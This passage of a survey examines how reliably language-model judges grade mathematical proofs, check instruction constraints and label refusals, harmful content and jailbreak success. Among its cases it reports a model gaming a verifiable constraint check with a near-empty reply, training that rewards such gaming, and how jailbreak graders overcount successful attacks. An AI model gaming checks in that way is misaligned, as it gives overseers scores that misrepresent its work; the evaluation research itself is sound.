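Ospanov and colleagues use 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value, following guidelines on automated scoring in education, and no standard set-up reached it. Without the reference and scheme, the best result was 0.53. Agreement between the experts was 0.76.

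The extra material helped on average, but it made GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-27B worse and much more generous graders. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models tend to go down the marking scheme and award most of the points on each line. They also made each flawed solution by editing a correct one, which may add to the generosity because a judge that looks for resemblance to the reference will find plenty.

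The test covered only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between judges mean little. The 0.69 figure is also the best of more than 50 combinations of model and method, so luck probably raised it. The researchers planted the errors and graded the results themselves. Errors that models make on their own may be easier or harder to find.

The experts' kappa of 0.76, however, looks too low given their other results. Their grades had a root-mean-square difference of 1.09 points, compared with 1.87 between the best judge's grades and the final ones. The best judge's kappa of 0.69 implies that the average squared difference expected by chance is about 11. If the experts' grades were spread as widely as the final grades, their kappa would be about 0.89 (1 − 1.2/11), and the judges would be further behind them than the difference between 0.69 and 0.76.

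Ospanov and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, in which the model writes a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair individual grades are, rating the promising ones more often. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose to 0.63 and its average error fell to +0.34 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa was 0.66, the same as with the best ordinary majority vote, so the method seems to help most when a judge is too generous to begin with.

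### Where judges come close to people

Judges look much more reliable in the Open Proof Corpus. It contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen former olympiad contestants and finalists of national selections labelled each proof as correct or incorrect. When two people graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 matched the labels 89.3% of the time with one attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote of five. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 70.6%. GPT-4.1 reached 61.4%, below the 64% it would have scored by marking every proof incorrect.

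Dekoninck and colleagues call the best judges human-level, and the arithmetic roughly supports this. If each person independently mislabels 5% of proofs, two people agree about 90.5% of the time, and a perfect judge would match one person's labels 95% of the time. GPT-5 matched the human labels 89.3% of the time, so it would be wrong about 6% of the time, close to the 5% assumed for a human grader. However, the human figure comes from a different sample of proofs, and for much of the project the graders also saw notes from o4-mini on possible flaws, though Dekoninck and colleagues found no sign that the notes had biased the labels.

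Three of four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs, a pattern also seen with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91.6% of o3's proofs and 79.4% of its own. A model can still be useful for choosing among its own attempts. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem, 26% were correct on average. When it graded each proof and chose one it rated highly, the share correct rose to 36%, and when it compared the proofs in pairs, the share rose to 47%.

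IMO-GradingBench has finer labels. Luong, Hwang and colleagues describe it in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They assembled it from 1,000 solutions to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each solution has a human grade from 0 to 7, and to reduce noise, they group the grades into four labels: correct, almost, partial and incorrect.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used this set to test whether cheap judges are good enough. The judges saw a reference solution but not the marking scheme, and a grade of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human graders on 87.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 86.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. The differences among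 the four judges are within the margin of error, but GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Opus.

Grayzel ran only the cheap judges on all 1,000 solutions. The error rates below are calculated from the published results.

| Judge or rule | Kappa | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.717 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.668 | 18% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.604 | 28% | 5% |
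| Majority of the three | 0.711 | 16% | 9% |
| All three must pass it | 0.725 | 7% | 22% |

Requiring all three judges to pass a proof cut false acceptances to 7% but also rejected more than a fifth of the valid proofs. The same trade-off appeared on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 proofs, but there Gemma 4 went from worst judge to best and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from best to worst. Someone choosing a proof judge can rely more on the effect of a unanimous vote than on how individual judges rank.

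Some of the remaining disagreements may be due to mistakes by the human graders. When GPT-5.5 re-graded 40 proofs on which the unanimous rule and the human grader had differed, its grade matched the human's on 22 and the judges' on 18.

Automatic graders for whole benchmarks also do well. IMO-ProofBench, a companion to IMO-GradingBench, comes with a grader that receives detailed solutions and marking rules. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between this grader's scores and human grades, but cautions that the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. When experts graded one full run from each of two Gemini models for the paper, their scores were close to the automatic ones.

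### Why the results differ

The grading scale explains a good part of the difference. A pass-or-fail judge only has to decide whether a proof passes. GPT-5 matched 89% of the correct-or-incorrect labels in the Open Proof Corpus, but it gave the exact grade on only about 29% of the planted-error solutions, even when given the marking scheme. The two experts agreed with each other on the grade 58% of the time.

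The grading scale can also cause errors. Grayzel's judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a 4 or 5 down to 1 or up to 6, which is a pass. Of the 45 proofs that the unanimous rule wrongly passed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a kappa of 0.72 on IMO-GradingBench and 0.69 on the planted errors. These figures can't be compared to judge which task is harder, because the first is ordinary kappa on a pass-or-fail decision and the second gives partial credit for coming close. The judge seems similarly severe on both tasks, grading about 0.8 points too low in a sample of the first set and 0.7 too low on the second.

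Judges' reliability also depends on the kind of error. Many proofs with natural errors fail badly. On ProofBench, about two thirds of the failing proofs scored 0 or 1, and a judge can reject those without finding a subtle flaw. The planted errors, by contrast, are in solutions that are otherwise correct. DeepSeek-V3.2's weighted kappa also varied with who planted the errors. It was 0.65 when people had planted them and 0.77 on a larger set planted by Claude Opus 4.6. QEDBench uses natural errors, but Gonzalez and colleagues note that many proofs, in analysis for instance, score 0.75, just below the pass mark. That probably makes its flawed proofs harder to reject than most of those on ProofBench.

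In the Open Proof Corpus, adding the official solution changed the accuracy of eight judges by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of these changes was clearly more than chance. Grayzel, however, argues that a reference solution lets cheap judges match expensive ones, and points to a study without references in which the cheap judges trailed by about 10%. References helped much more on the finance questions of Krumdick and colleagues than in the Open Proof Corpus, probably because the judge could compare final answers. A reference proof shows only one valid approach, and the judge still has to find the faulty step in a proof that may take another.

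QEDBench's judges passed many flawed proofs even with detailed rubrics, so a judge's good record on olympiad problems is weak evidence of how well it grades university mathematics. QEDBench's fine pass mark and the score-first procedure could each explain part of the gap between olympiad and university results, but none of these studies varies them separately.

### Proofs that a program can check

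Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. Nobody has to grade the argument, and persuasive writing doesn't affect the result.

Models used to be much worse at producing formal proofs than proofs in ordinary language. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary-language proofs for almost 83% of a set of university competition problems, while the best openly available formal prover solved less than 19% of the benchmark from which the set was drawn. Formal provers have improved a great deal since, but Grayzel expects people and models to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal methods cover the breadth of research mathematics.

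Someone who knows the subject still has to check that the formal statement and the definitions behind it match the intended claim, but can leave checking the proof to Lean. If someone formalises only the half of the divisor claim that concerns squares, Lean will accept the incomplete third attempt as a full proof. If someone mistakenly assumes that n is both prime and a perfect square, Lean will accept a proof that n has 24 divisors, or any other number of them, because no such n exists and anything follows from a contradiction.

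## Instruction following checked constraint by constraint

Instruction following was one of GPT-4o's best areas as a judge in JUDGE-BENCH, yet precise instructions were the hardest part of RewardBench 2 for nearly every judge. Both results can be right, because "instruction following" covers three different jobs:

- noticing that an answer responds to the wrong request
- checking a mechanical constraint, such as a banned letter or a word limit
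- judging a soft requirement, such as a friendly tone

JUDGE-BENCH took its pairs from LLMBar, which mostly tests whether a judge notices that a response answers the wrong request. The precise instructions in RewardBench 2 are mechanical constraints. RewardBench 2 tests for answers to the wrong request separately, in a category called Focus, where most judges do much better than they do on the precise instructions.

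### One instruction, three constraints

Suppose a user asks why people sleep and wants an answer of exactly two sentences, with no letter "u" and wording that suits a small child. One model writes, "Sleep lets the body rest and grow, like a garden at night. In the morning, kids wake ready to jump and play." Another writes, "Sleep is when the body rests. It helps kids grow and play."

Most people would prefer the first answer, but "jump" contains a "u", so that answer meets only two of the three constraints, while the plainer answer meets all of them. A judge that has to pick the better answer can easily choose the wrong one. Asking it whether the first answer contains a "u" is a narrower question, but still difficult because language models receive text as tokens rather than letters.

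Suppose an instruction asks for a two-sentence answer to a question, worded for a small child and without the letter "u". A one-line program can find any "u". It can also count sentences by counting full stops, though the full stop in "Dr. Lee" would make the count one too high. No simple program can check whether the wording suits a small child. The letter and sentence checks would pass an answer that ignores the question, such as "A cat sat. Rain fell."

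### What a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify. According to *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), IFEval has 25 types of constraint, and a later benchmark, IFBench, added 58 more.

Some constraints look mechanical but aren't. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for ten titles of no more than eight words each, where a program has to find the titles before it can count anything. Another is to put every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold. A program can detect bold type but can't reliably tell which adjectives express feelings.

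Many benchmarks therefore check some constraints with code and others with a language-model judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses code for format, vocabulary and syntax and a GPT-4o-mini judge for meaning, and reports agreement of 0.82 between that judge and human annotators. The coded checks give a score between 0 and 1, with the pass mark set at 0.5, so an answer can pass a constraint that it only half meets.

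Xu and colleagues also use both methods. When they changed the judge, a model's score on soft requirements moved by 5 to 9 points, though the ranking of models stayed nearly the same. They recommend using programs to check format constraints and trusting a judge's ranking more than its scores.

A program that checks only the constraint can also give full credit to a poor answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) describe a request that required exactly five numbers in the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the program gave it full credit. Three language-model judges rated the reply's quality at 2.0 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for the same model's answer without the constraint.

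Training only on the program's verdict makes this worse. In five small models, it raised the average constraint score from 27% to 45% and lowered the average quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0. The quality ratings come from a language-model judge, which also makes errors, but those errors alone are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

### Polish against obedience in LLMBar

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar to find out whether judges choose the answer that follows the instruction or the one that reads better. It has 100 ordinary pairs and 319 trick pairs. The largest group of trick pairs came about like this:

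1. The researchers took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a similar but different one.
2. A weak model answered the original instruction.
3. A well-written answer to the similar instruction, usually from a stronger model, served as the wrong answer.
4. ChatGPT-based judges compared the two answers eight times, and the researchers dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right.
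5. The researchers checked the remaining pairs by hand and edited or discarded any without a clear winner.

Two experts agreed on 57 of 60 trick pairs (95%), in which one answer followed the instruction and the other was more polished. GPT-4 picked the right answer 73.1% of the time with a plain prompt and 80.8% when told to prioritize following the instruction. Its best score was 82.8%, when it also wrote its own criteria and answer first. ChatGPT scored only 30.6%, but the researchers had used it to select the pairs, which may have lowered its score. Llama 2 70B had no part in the selection and still scored only 37.1%, so weaker judges did prefer the polished answer to the one that followed the instruction.

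A smaller experiment in the same paper nearly explains the puzzle on its own. Zeng and colleagues took 89 pairs and added a mechanical constraint, such as "exactly 23 words", that the weaker answer met and the better one broke. They also stated in the instruction that the constraint mattered more than quality. With the same prompt, GPT-4 scored 80.8% on the trick pairs but 46.6% on these, slightly below chance. With its best prompt, it scored 55.6% on these pairs.

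Wen and colleagues tested newer judges on both jobs, with a prompt that told them to put instruction following first.

| Judge | LLMBar trick pairs (chance 50%) | RewardBench 2 precise instructions (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1 | 68.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 38.1 |

The five judges score within 6 points of each other on LLMBar, but their scores on precise instructions span 41 points. Llama gets 66% of the way from chance to a perfect score on LLMBar but only 17% of the way on precise instructions. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge in this group, gets 77% and 73% of the way, so it does almost as well on precise instructions as on LLMBar. Reasoning before the verdict probably helps, since it lets a judge count words or spell them out. But reasoning isn't enough by itself, because GLM-4.6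 also reasons and got only about half of the precise instructions right.

### Ranking several answers against a checklist

In LLMBar and RewardBench 2, a judge only has to pick the best answer. In training, a judge often has to rank many answers of mixed quality, and IF-RewardBench tests that. It has 842 instructions, including conversations and system prompts (standing instructions from a developer), with five or six constraints each on average. All eight answers to an instruction came from the same model, so that differences in writing style would matter less. Two people checked each answer against every constraint and a third settled disagreements, except where the source benchmark supplied a program to check the answers.

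Wen and colleagues count one answer as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. By this rule, the plain answer about sleep beats the polished one. A third answer with no "u" but three sentences could not be ranked against the polished one, because each breaks a constraint that the other meets.

They measure ranking with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when the judge orders every pair correctly, 0 when it does no better than chance and −1 when it reverses every pair. Without ties, 0.6 would mean 80% of pairs are in the right order. The table also gives an F1 score for broken constraints, which is high only if the judge finds most of them and raises few false alarms.

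| Judge | Broken constraints (F1) | Ranking with checklist | Ranking without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.76 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.68 | 0.61 | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Gemini 3 Pro is some way behind people at ranking answers but fairly close to them at finding broken constraints. No specialised reward model scored above 0.13. Judges were also worse at ranking answers from stronger models.

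These gaps shrink a good deal when judges are used to select answers. On 300 new instructions, Wen and colleagues had each judge pick the best of eight answers using a checklist. The answers that Gemini 3 Flash picked met 85% of their constraints, while those picked by Qwen 2.5 7B, which ranks answers barely better than chance, met 81%. Most answers meet most constraints, so even a poor choice usually looks acceptable.

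### Single items that judges dispute

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) test judges on one checklist item at a time. They started with more than 20,000 items and had four models judge each answer's whole checklist at once. They threw out the items all four agreed on, then had the same models judge the remaining items one by one. The 2,034 items the models now agreed on form the easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts, and the 1,452 items these two agreed on form the hard set.

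The labels therefore come from models. On a sample of 160 items, they matched human labels 85% of the time.

Balanced accuracy on the hard set was 84.8% for o3, 83.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 72.3% for GPT-5.1, 56.0% for GPT-4o and 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with chance at 50%. Some of these scores reflect how the researchers built the set more than how well the models judge. The top scorer, o3, helped write the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models whose disagreements defined the hard set, so for each item at least one of the four had to be wrong. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o had neither role, so the 27-point gap between them is better evidence of judging ability. Many instruction-following benchmarks used GPT-4o as their judge, so its score is a reason to be cautious about older results.

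### Which failures judges miss

Judges differ in which kind of constraint they check least accurately. This table gives their accuracy, in percent, on RubricEval items. "Form" covers counts, formats and ordering.

| Type of item | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B Instruct | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 67.0 | 77.6 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Content | 72.2 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| Style | 74.7 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
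| General quality | 70.8 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 84.5 |

GPT-4o does worst on form, the category on which the reasoning models o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b do best. Wen and colleagues also found that judges with a checklist do best on numerical and format constraints. These judges do worst on style and situation, which includes playing a character, and this is also where they trail people most. As judges improve, soft requirements like these are likely to replace banned letters and word counts as their main weakness. Judges also have more trouble with conditional instructions, such as "write in English if the painting shows an animal, and otherwise in Chinese".

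Judges also often miss partial failures. For *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or broken, and they agreed closely (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.88 on a shared sample). Most language-model judges were more likely to label a partly met constraint as met than as partly met.

Accuracy barely reflects this, because 555 of the 653 constraints were met and a judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 85.8%. The average F1 over the three labels is more informative. Always answering "met" would give about 0.31, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.64, despite a lower accuracy of 82.8%.

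One study seems to find the opposite problem. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) asked models to write one answer that satisfied a constraint and another that broke it. Their four judges caught more than 98% of the violations but also failed 9% to 15% of the answers meant to comply. Some of those answers may really have broken the constraint, since the researchers checked only some of them by hand. The 98% is a poor guide to how many accidental violations a judge will catch, because a model told to break a rule will usually break it plainly, whereas a model trying to avoid the letter "u" might overlook the one in "jump". The researchers had also removed constraints on which three of the four judges often disagreed.

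### Harmless changes in wording

Lee, Koh and colleagues also tested changes that should have made no difference. In some tests they reordered the constraints, reformatted the list or moved sections of the prompt. In others they paraphrased the answer or rearranged its parts, and kept only the versions whose labels people confirmed were unchanged.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning on, changed 6.2% of its verdicts when the prompt changed and 4.0% when the answer changed. Two runs on identical input differed on 2.5% of verdicts, even with a setting that made its output more random, so the wording had some effect of its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the smallest share of verdicts when the prompt changed, at 2.9%. For most judges, the rewording corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong.

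The effect of reasoning on stability varied. With reasoning on, Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more accurate (84.8%, up from 82.2%), but the share of constraints on which its verdicts differed across five runs rose from 2.9% to 14.1%.

### Whether a checklist helps

Every judge that Wen and colleagues tested both with and without a checklist ranked answers better overall with one. For strong judges, the gain came almost entirely from conversations and system prompts. On single requests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.59 without the checklist and 0.56 with it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.40 without it and 0.36 with it. On conversations, the checklist raised Gemini 3 Flash from 0.46 to 0.60 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.26 to 0.41.

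The checklist probably helps there because people had already decided which constraints applied. They had revised each list to remove constraints that no longer applied by the end of the conversation and to resolve conflicts. In one item, the developer requires exactly one sentence and the user asks for at least two. The developer's instruction should take priority, so the checklist includes only that one. Without a checklist, most judges preferred the answer that obeyed the user, and GLM-4.6 scored −0.57 on such items, far worse than chance. A judge that has to write its own checklist could make the same mistake when writing it.

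Judging one item per call seems to work better than judging the whole list at once. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% on a sample of RubricEval when it judged items separately and 70.4% when it judged them together. But this comparison favours separate judging, because Pan and colleagues kept only the items that caused disagreement when models judged whole checklists. They also took the easy set's labels from the verdicts that GPT-4.1 and three other models gave when judging items separately. On the hard set, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 decided the labels, the advantage of separate judging was only 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen 2.5 32B.

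Another of their tests needs no labels, so it avoids the problem. Three judges scored the same set of answers from a small Qwen model. Their scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they checked whole lists without reasoning, but only from 62% to 74% when they reasoned about one item at a time. Checking items one at a time takes ten calls for a ten-item checklist, and each call includes the full instruction and answer.

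## Safety and refusals judged against a policy

A judge can find a word limit in the request itself, but safety rules usually come from a company's usage policy, a benchmark's list of forbidden topics, or a labeller's own idea of harm. Researchers also use "safety" for four different judgments.

| Judgment | What the label records | Who sets the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer refuse? | Whether people read the answer as declining | The researchers who define "refusal" |
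| Should it have refused? | Usually whether the request came from a harmful or a harmless set | Whoever built the test set |
| Is the content harmful? | Whether the answer breaks a rule about content | A company, a benchmark or a research team |
| Did an attack succeed? | Whether the model gave the help that a harmful request sought | Whoever designed the attack benchmark |

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and a model replies, "I can't help with that, but never combine bleach with ammonia." The request is harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse, but whether it did refuse depends on the definition of refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts any answer with a refusal sentence as a refusal, even if the requested content follows. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) counts only answers that decline and don't deliver the content.

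*Safety Mid-Training* tells the judge in the prompt whether a refusal is right, based on which test set the request came from. For harmful content, by contrast, the judge has to apply a policy. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o received a list of prohibited uses along with each request and answer, and agreed with a human annotator on 86.0% of 400 outputs (kappa 0.738).

### Recognising a refusal

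Judges are good at recognising refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* compared seven detectors on 2,250 answers to XSTest, a set of requests designed to test whether models refuse too much. The best detector matched the human label 95.1% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 97.9% of the time. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard matched the human majority on 89.5% of answers, while pairs of people agreed on 89.7% to 95.3%.

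In most of the remaining mistakes, judges label as a refusal what people label as an answer. *DDOR* (2026) reports six such mistakes in 400 answers and no missed refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of the eight errors were of this kind, in a sample chosen to favour difficult answers.

A detector can also do much worse on answers from an unusual model. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 answers that a small judge had labelled as refusals, and found a real answer in 27.2% of them. These errors were concentrated in small models that wrote long, hedged and off-topic replies. For one of these models, correcting the labels cut the apparent effect of safety training from 20.5% to 1.9%.

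### The same answers judged for harm

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two people and two judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, label 185 answers to harmful requests for refusal and, separately, for unsafe help. The judges matched the human labels on 182 and 183 answers for refusal (kappas of 0.921 and 0.946), and on 178 and 177 for unsafe help (0.780 and 0.755). The margins of error overlap, so it isn't certain that the judges were less reliable on unsafe help. The two people agreed with each other almost perfectly on both questions, which suggests that the unsafe-help labels were not especially ambiguous.

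Nearly all the judges' errors on harm were false alarms. The published figures imply that people found about 15 of the 185 answers unsafe. Claude flagged about 20 and was wrong about six of them, so nearly a third of its flags were false even though it agreed with people on 96% of the answers.

The two judges also seem to have different thresholds for calling an answer unsafe. In an earlier pilot, replacing one judge with the other raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's unsafe rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. The stricter judge flagged nearly every answer the other did, plus 266 more. By contrast, when they disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal, each judge was the one that labeled it a refusal about half the time.

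### Why benchmark scores can be so high

In a typical refusal pair, one answer declines and the other complies. A judge that detects refusals and picks the type of answer the labels favour can score over 90% without assessing the content, as on RewardBench 2's safety subset, where declining is always right. Judges should therefore do worse on pairs without refusals.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) allows a partial test of this. It compares six automatic graders of jailbreak attacks on two sets of human-labeled answers, one with 400 answers, including refusals, and one with 330 answers and no refusals. The best grader, JADES, splits the harmful request into parts and scores the answer on each. It was 92.3% accurate on the set with refusals and 95.2% on the set without them. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing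 the answer is, was 89.5% and 93.0% accurate.

Accuracy overstates how well the graders do on the second set, where only 73 of the 330 attacks succeeded and a grader that called every attack a failure would score 78%. The JailbreakBench grader, which gives a single overall verdict, had 85.5% accuracy there, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. Some graders therefore have trouble with answers that engage with the request, but the best graders do well on them, and the absence of refusals can't explain scores near chance.

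### An audit of answers that a judge had flagged

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found that judges performed near chance. They put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, an attack benchmark, to four open models using five methods, one of which was to ask directly. A version of StrongREJECT scored every answer, and people labelled only answers it had flagged as harmful.

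This produced 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The labellers assessed whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count. They found only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges, all of them safety classifiers from 2024, on 2,746 of these answers, half harmful and half harmless. Average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. It varied with each of the things they changed:

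- **Model.** When the attacker simply asked, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on answers from Gemma 27B.
- **Attack.** They measured how often JailJudge, another of the four, scored a harmful answer above a harmless one. On Llama's answers this ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, with 50% expected by chance. Moving the pass mark would therefore not have helped much.
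- **Type of harm.** Accuracy differed between categories and even more between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised the average to 70%, though the gain would probably be smaller on new answers, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests.

How the answers were selected explains part of this. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1.5% of all answers are harmful, only about 22% of the answers it flags will be harmful. StrongREJECT could therefore do well in Mu's test and still produce mostly false alarms here.

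Selection alone can't explain the failure of the other four judges. If their mistakes had nothing to do with StrongREJECT's, they would be as accurate on the answers it flagged as on any others, so they must be making many of the same mistakes. The audit supports this. Three of the four judges were each right only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that the other three all got wrong. As with code, a majority vote would not correct such errors.

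Both studies include the HarmBench classifier, which was 88.3% accurate on Mu's 400 answers. Those answers came from older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so the change of model may explain some of the difference, but neither study separates this effect from that of selection. Ambiguity is a less likely cause, because the most common human label in the audit was 1, and when the researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95%.

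The "coin flip" in the title therefore describes how four older classifiers performed on answers that another judge had already flagged, not how well current models judge safety in general. The result still matters a great deal for comparisons between attacks, because published attack success rates are calculated from flagged answers.

### How false alarms change a ranking of attacks

Researchers usually call an attack successful on a request if the judge flags any of the answers the attack produces. This favours attacks that make many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) considers a judge whose false alarms occur independently. If such a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. One attack in the audit, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

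Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that people found harmful. In the comparison they highlight, Best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the least successful. A developer who relied on the uncorrected figures could have worked on the wrong weakness.

The correction is rough. Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had not flagged, so the correction can lower a success rate but never raise one. It also works better for an attack that stops at its first flagged answer than for one that collects many. If one flagged answer in five is really harmful, and the answers are independent, then ten of them include at least one harmful answer 89% of the time. Answers to the same request are unlikely to be independent, but the benefit of having more answers is why Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several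 flagged answers per request before declaring a success.

### Violence and financial advice in six languages

Attack benchmarks mostly cover obvious harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) also covers advice in regulated fields such as finance, and automated decisions about people. GPT-4o-mini responded to 300 requests of this kind and 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects. Google Translate put the requests and responses into five more languages. Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

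The table shows how much the judges agreed with one another in English, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works for more than two raters. Raw agreement is in brackets.

| Question | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
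| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that judges are more reliable on overt harm than on regulated advice. But the researchers had no trusted labels, so their study measures consistency, not accuracy. When two judges disagree about an answer under the same policy, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Judges that agree can also all be wrong, as happened in the audit.

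The safety question did not include a detailed policy, which probably explains much of the disagreement about regulated advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of those answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. One judge with a different policy can lower average agreement substantially. If the other five judges always agreed with each other and Haiku agreed with them on one answer in five, raw agreement over the 15 pairs of judges would be (10 + 5 × 0.2) ÷ 15 = 73%, almost exactly the published figure.

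The comparison with violence isn't quite fair either, because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers. The judges were largely agreeing that a refusal is safe, which is weak evidence of whether they would spot violent content in an answer that complied.

More worryingly, judges contradicted themselves. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged versions of the same answer about regulated advice in different languages, its safety verdicts matched in about 87% of comparisons. In one case it judged the Hindi version unsafe for lacking warnings and the English original safe, though neither had any. Machine translation may explain some of the differences, but not this one if both versions lacked warnings.

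Other studies did compare judges with people in several languages and found better results. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a vote of three judges matched human labels about 94% of the time. Reviewers for *AfriGuard* (2026) agreed with more than 87% of a judge's labels on answers in African languages.

### Whether verdicts follow the policy

If safety depends on a policy, a good judge should change its verdicts when the policy changes, but not when only the policy's wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie tested whether judges do both in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026, earlier titled *Beyond Accuracy*). The judges read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then called the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe.

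The researchers rewrote the policy, for example by moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators certified that the rewrites kept its meaning. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The first two columns below show the percentage of verdicts that changed, minus the percentage that changed when the same prompt was repeated.

| Judge | All same-meaning rewrites | Exceptions moved to the front | Strict policy replaced by lenient |
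|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly responding to its content. The real change in policy moved at least 32% of verdicts. Rewording had its largest effect on Gemini 3 Flash, where a policy with restructured sentences moved 10.4% more verdicts than repetition did. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' claim that judges react to real changes and to mere rewording with "comparable strength".

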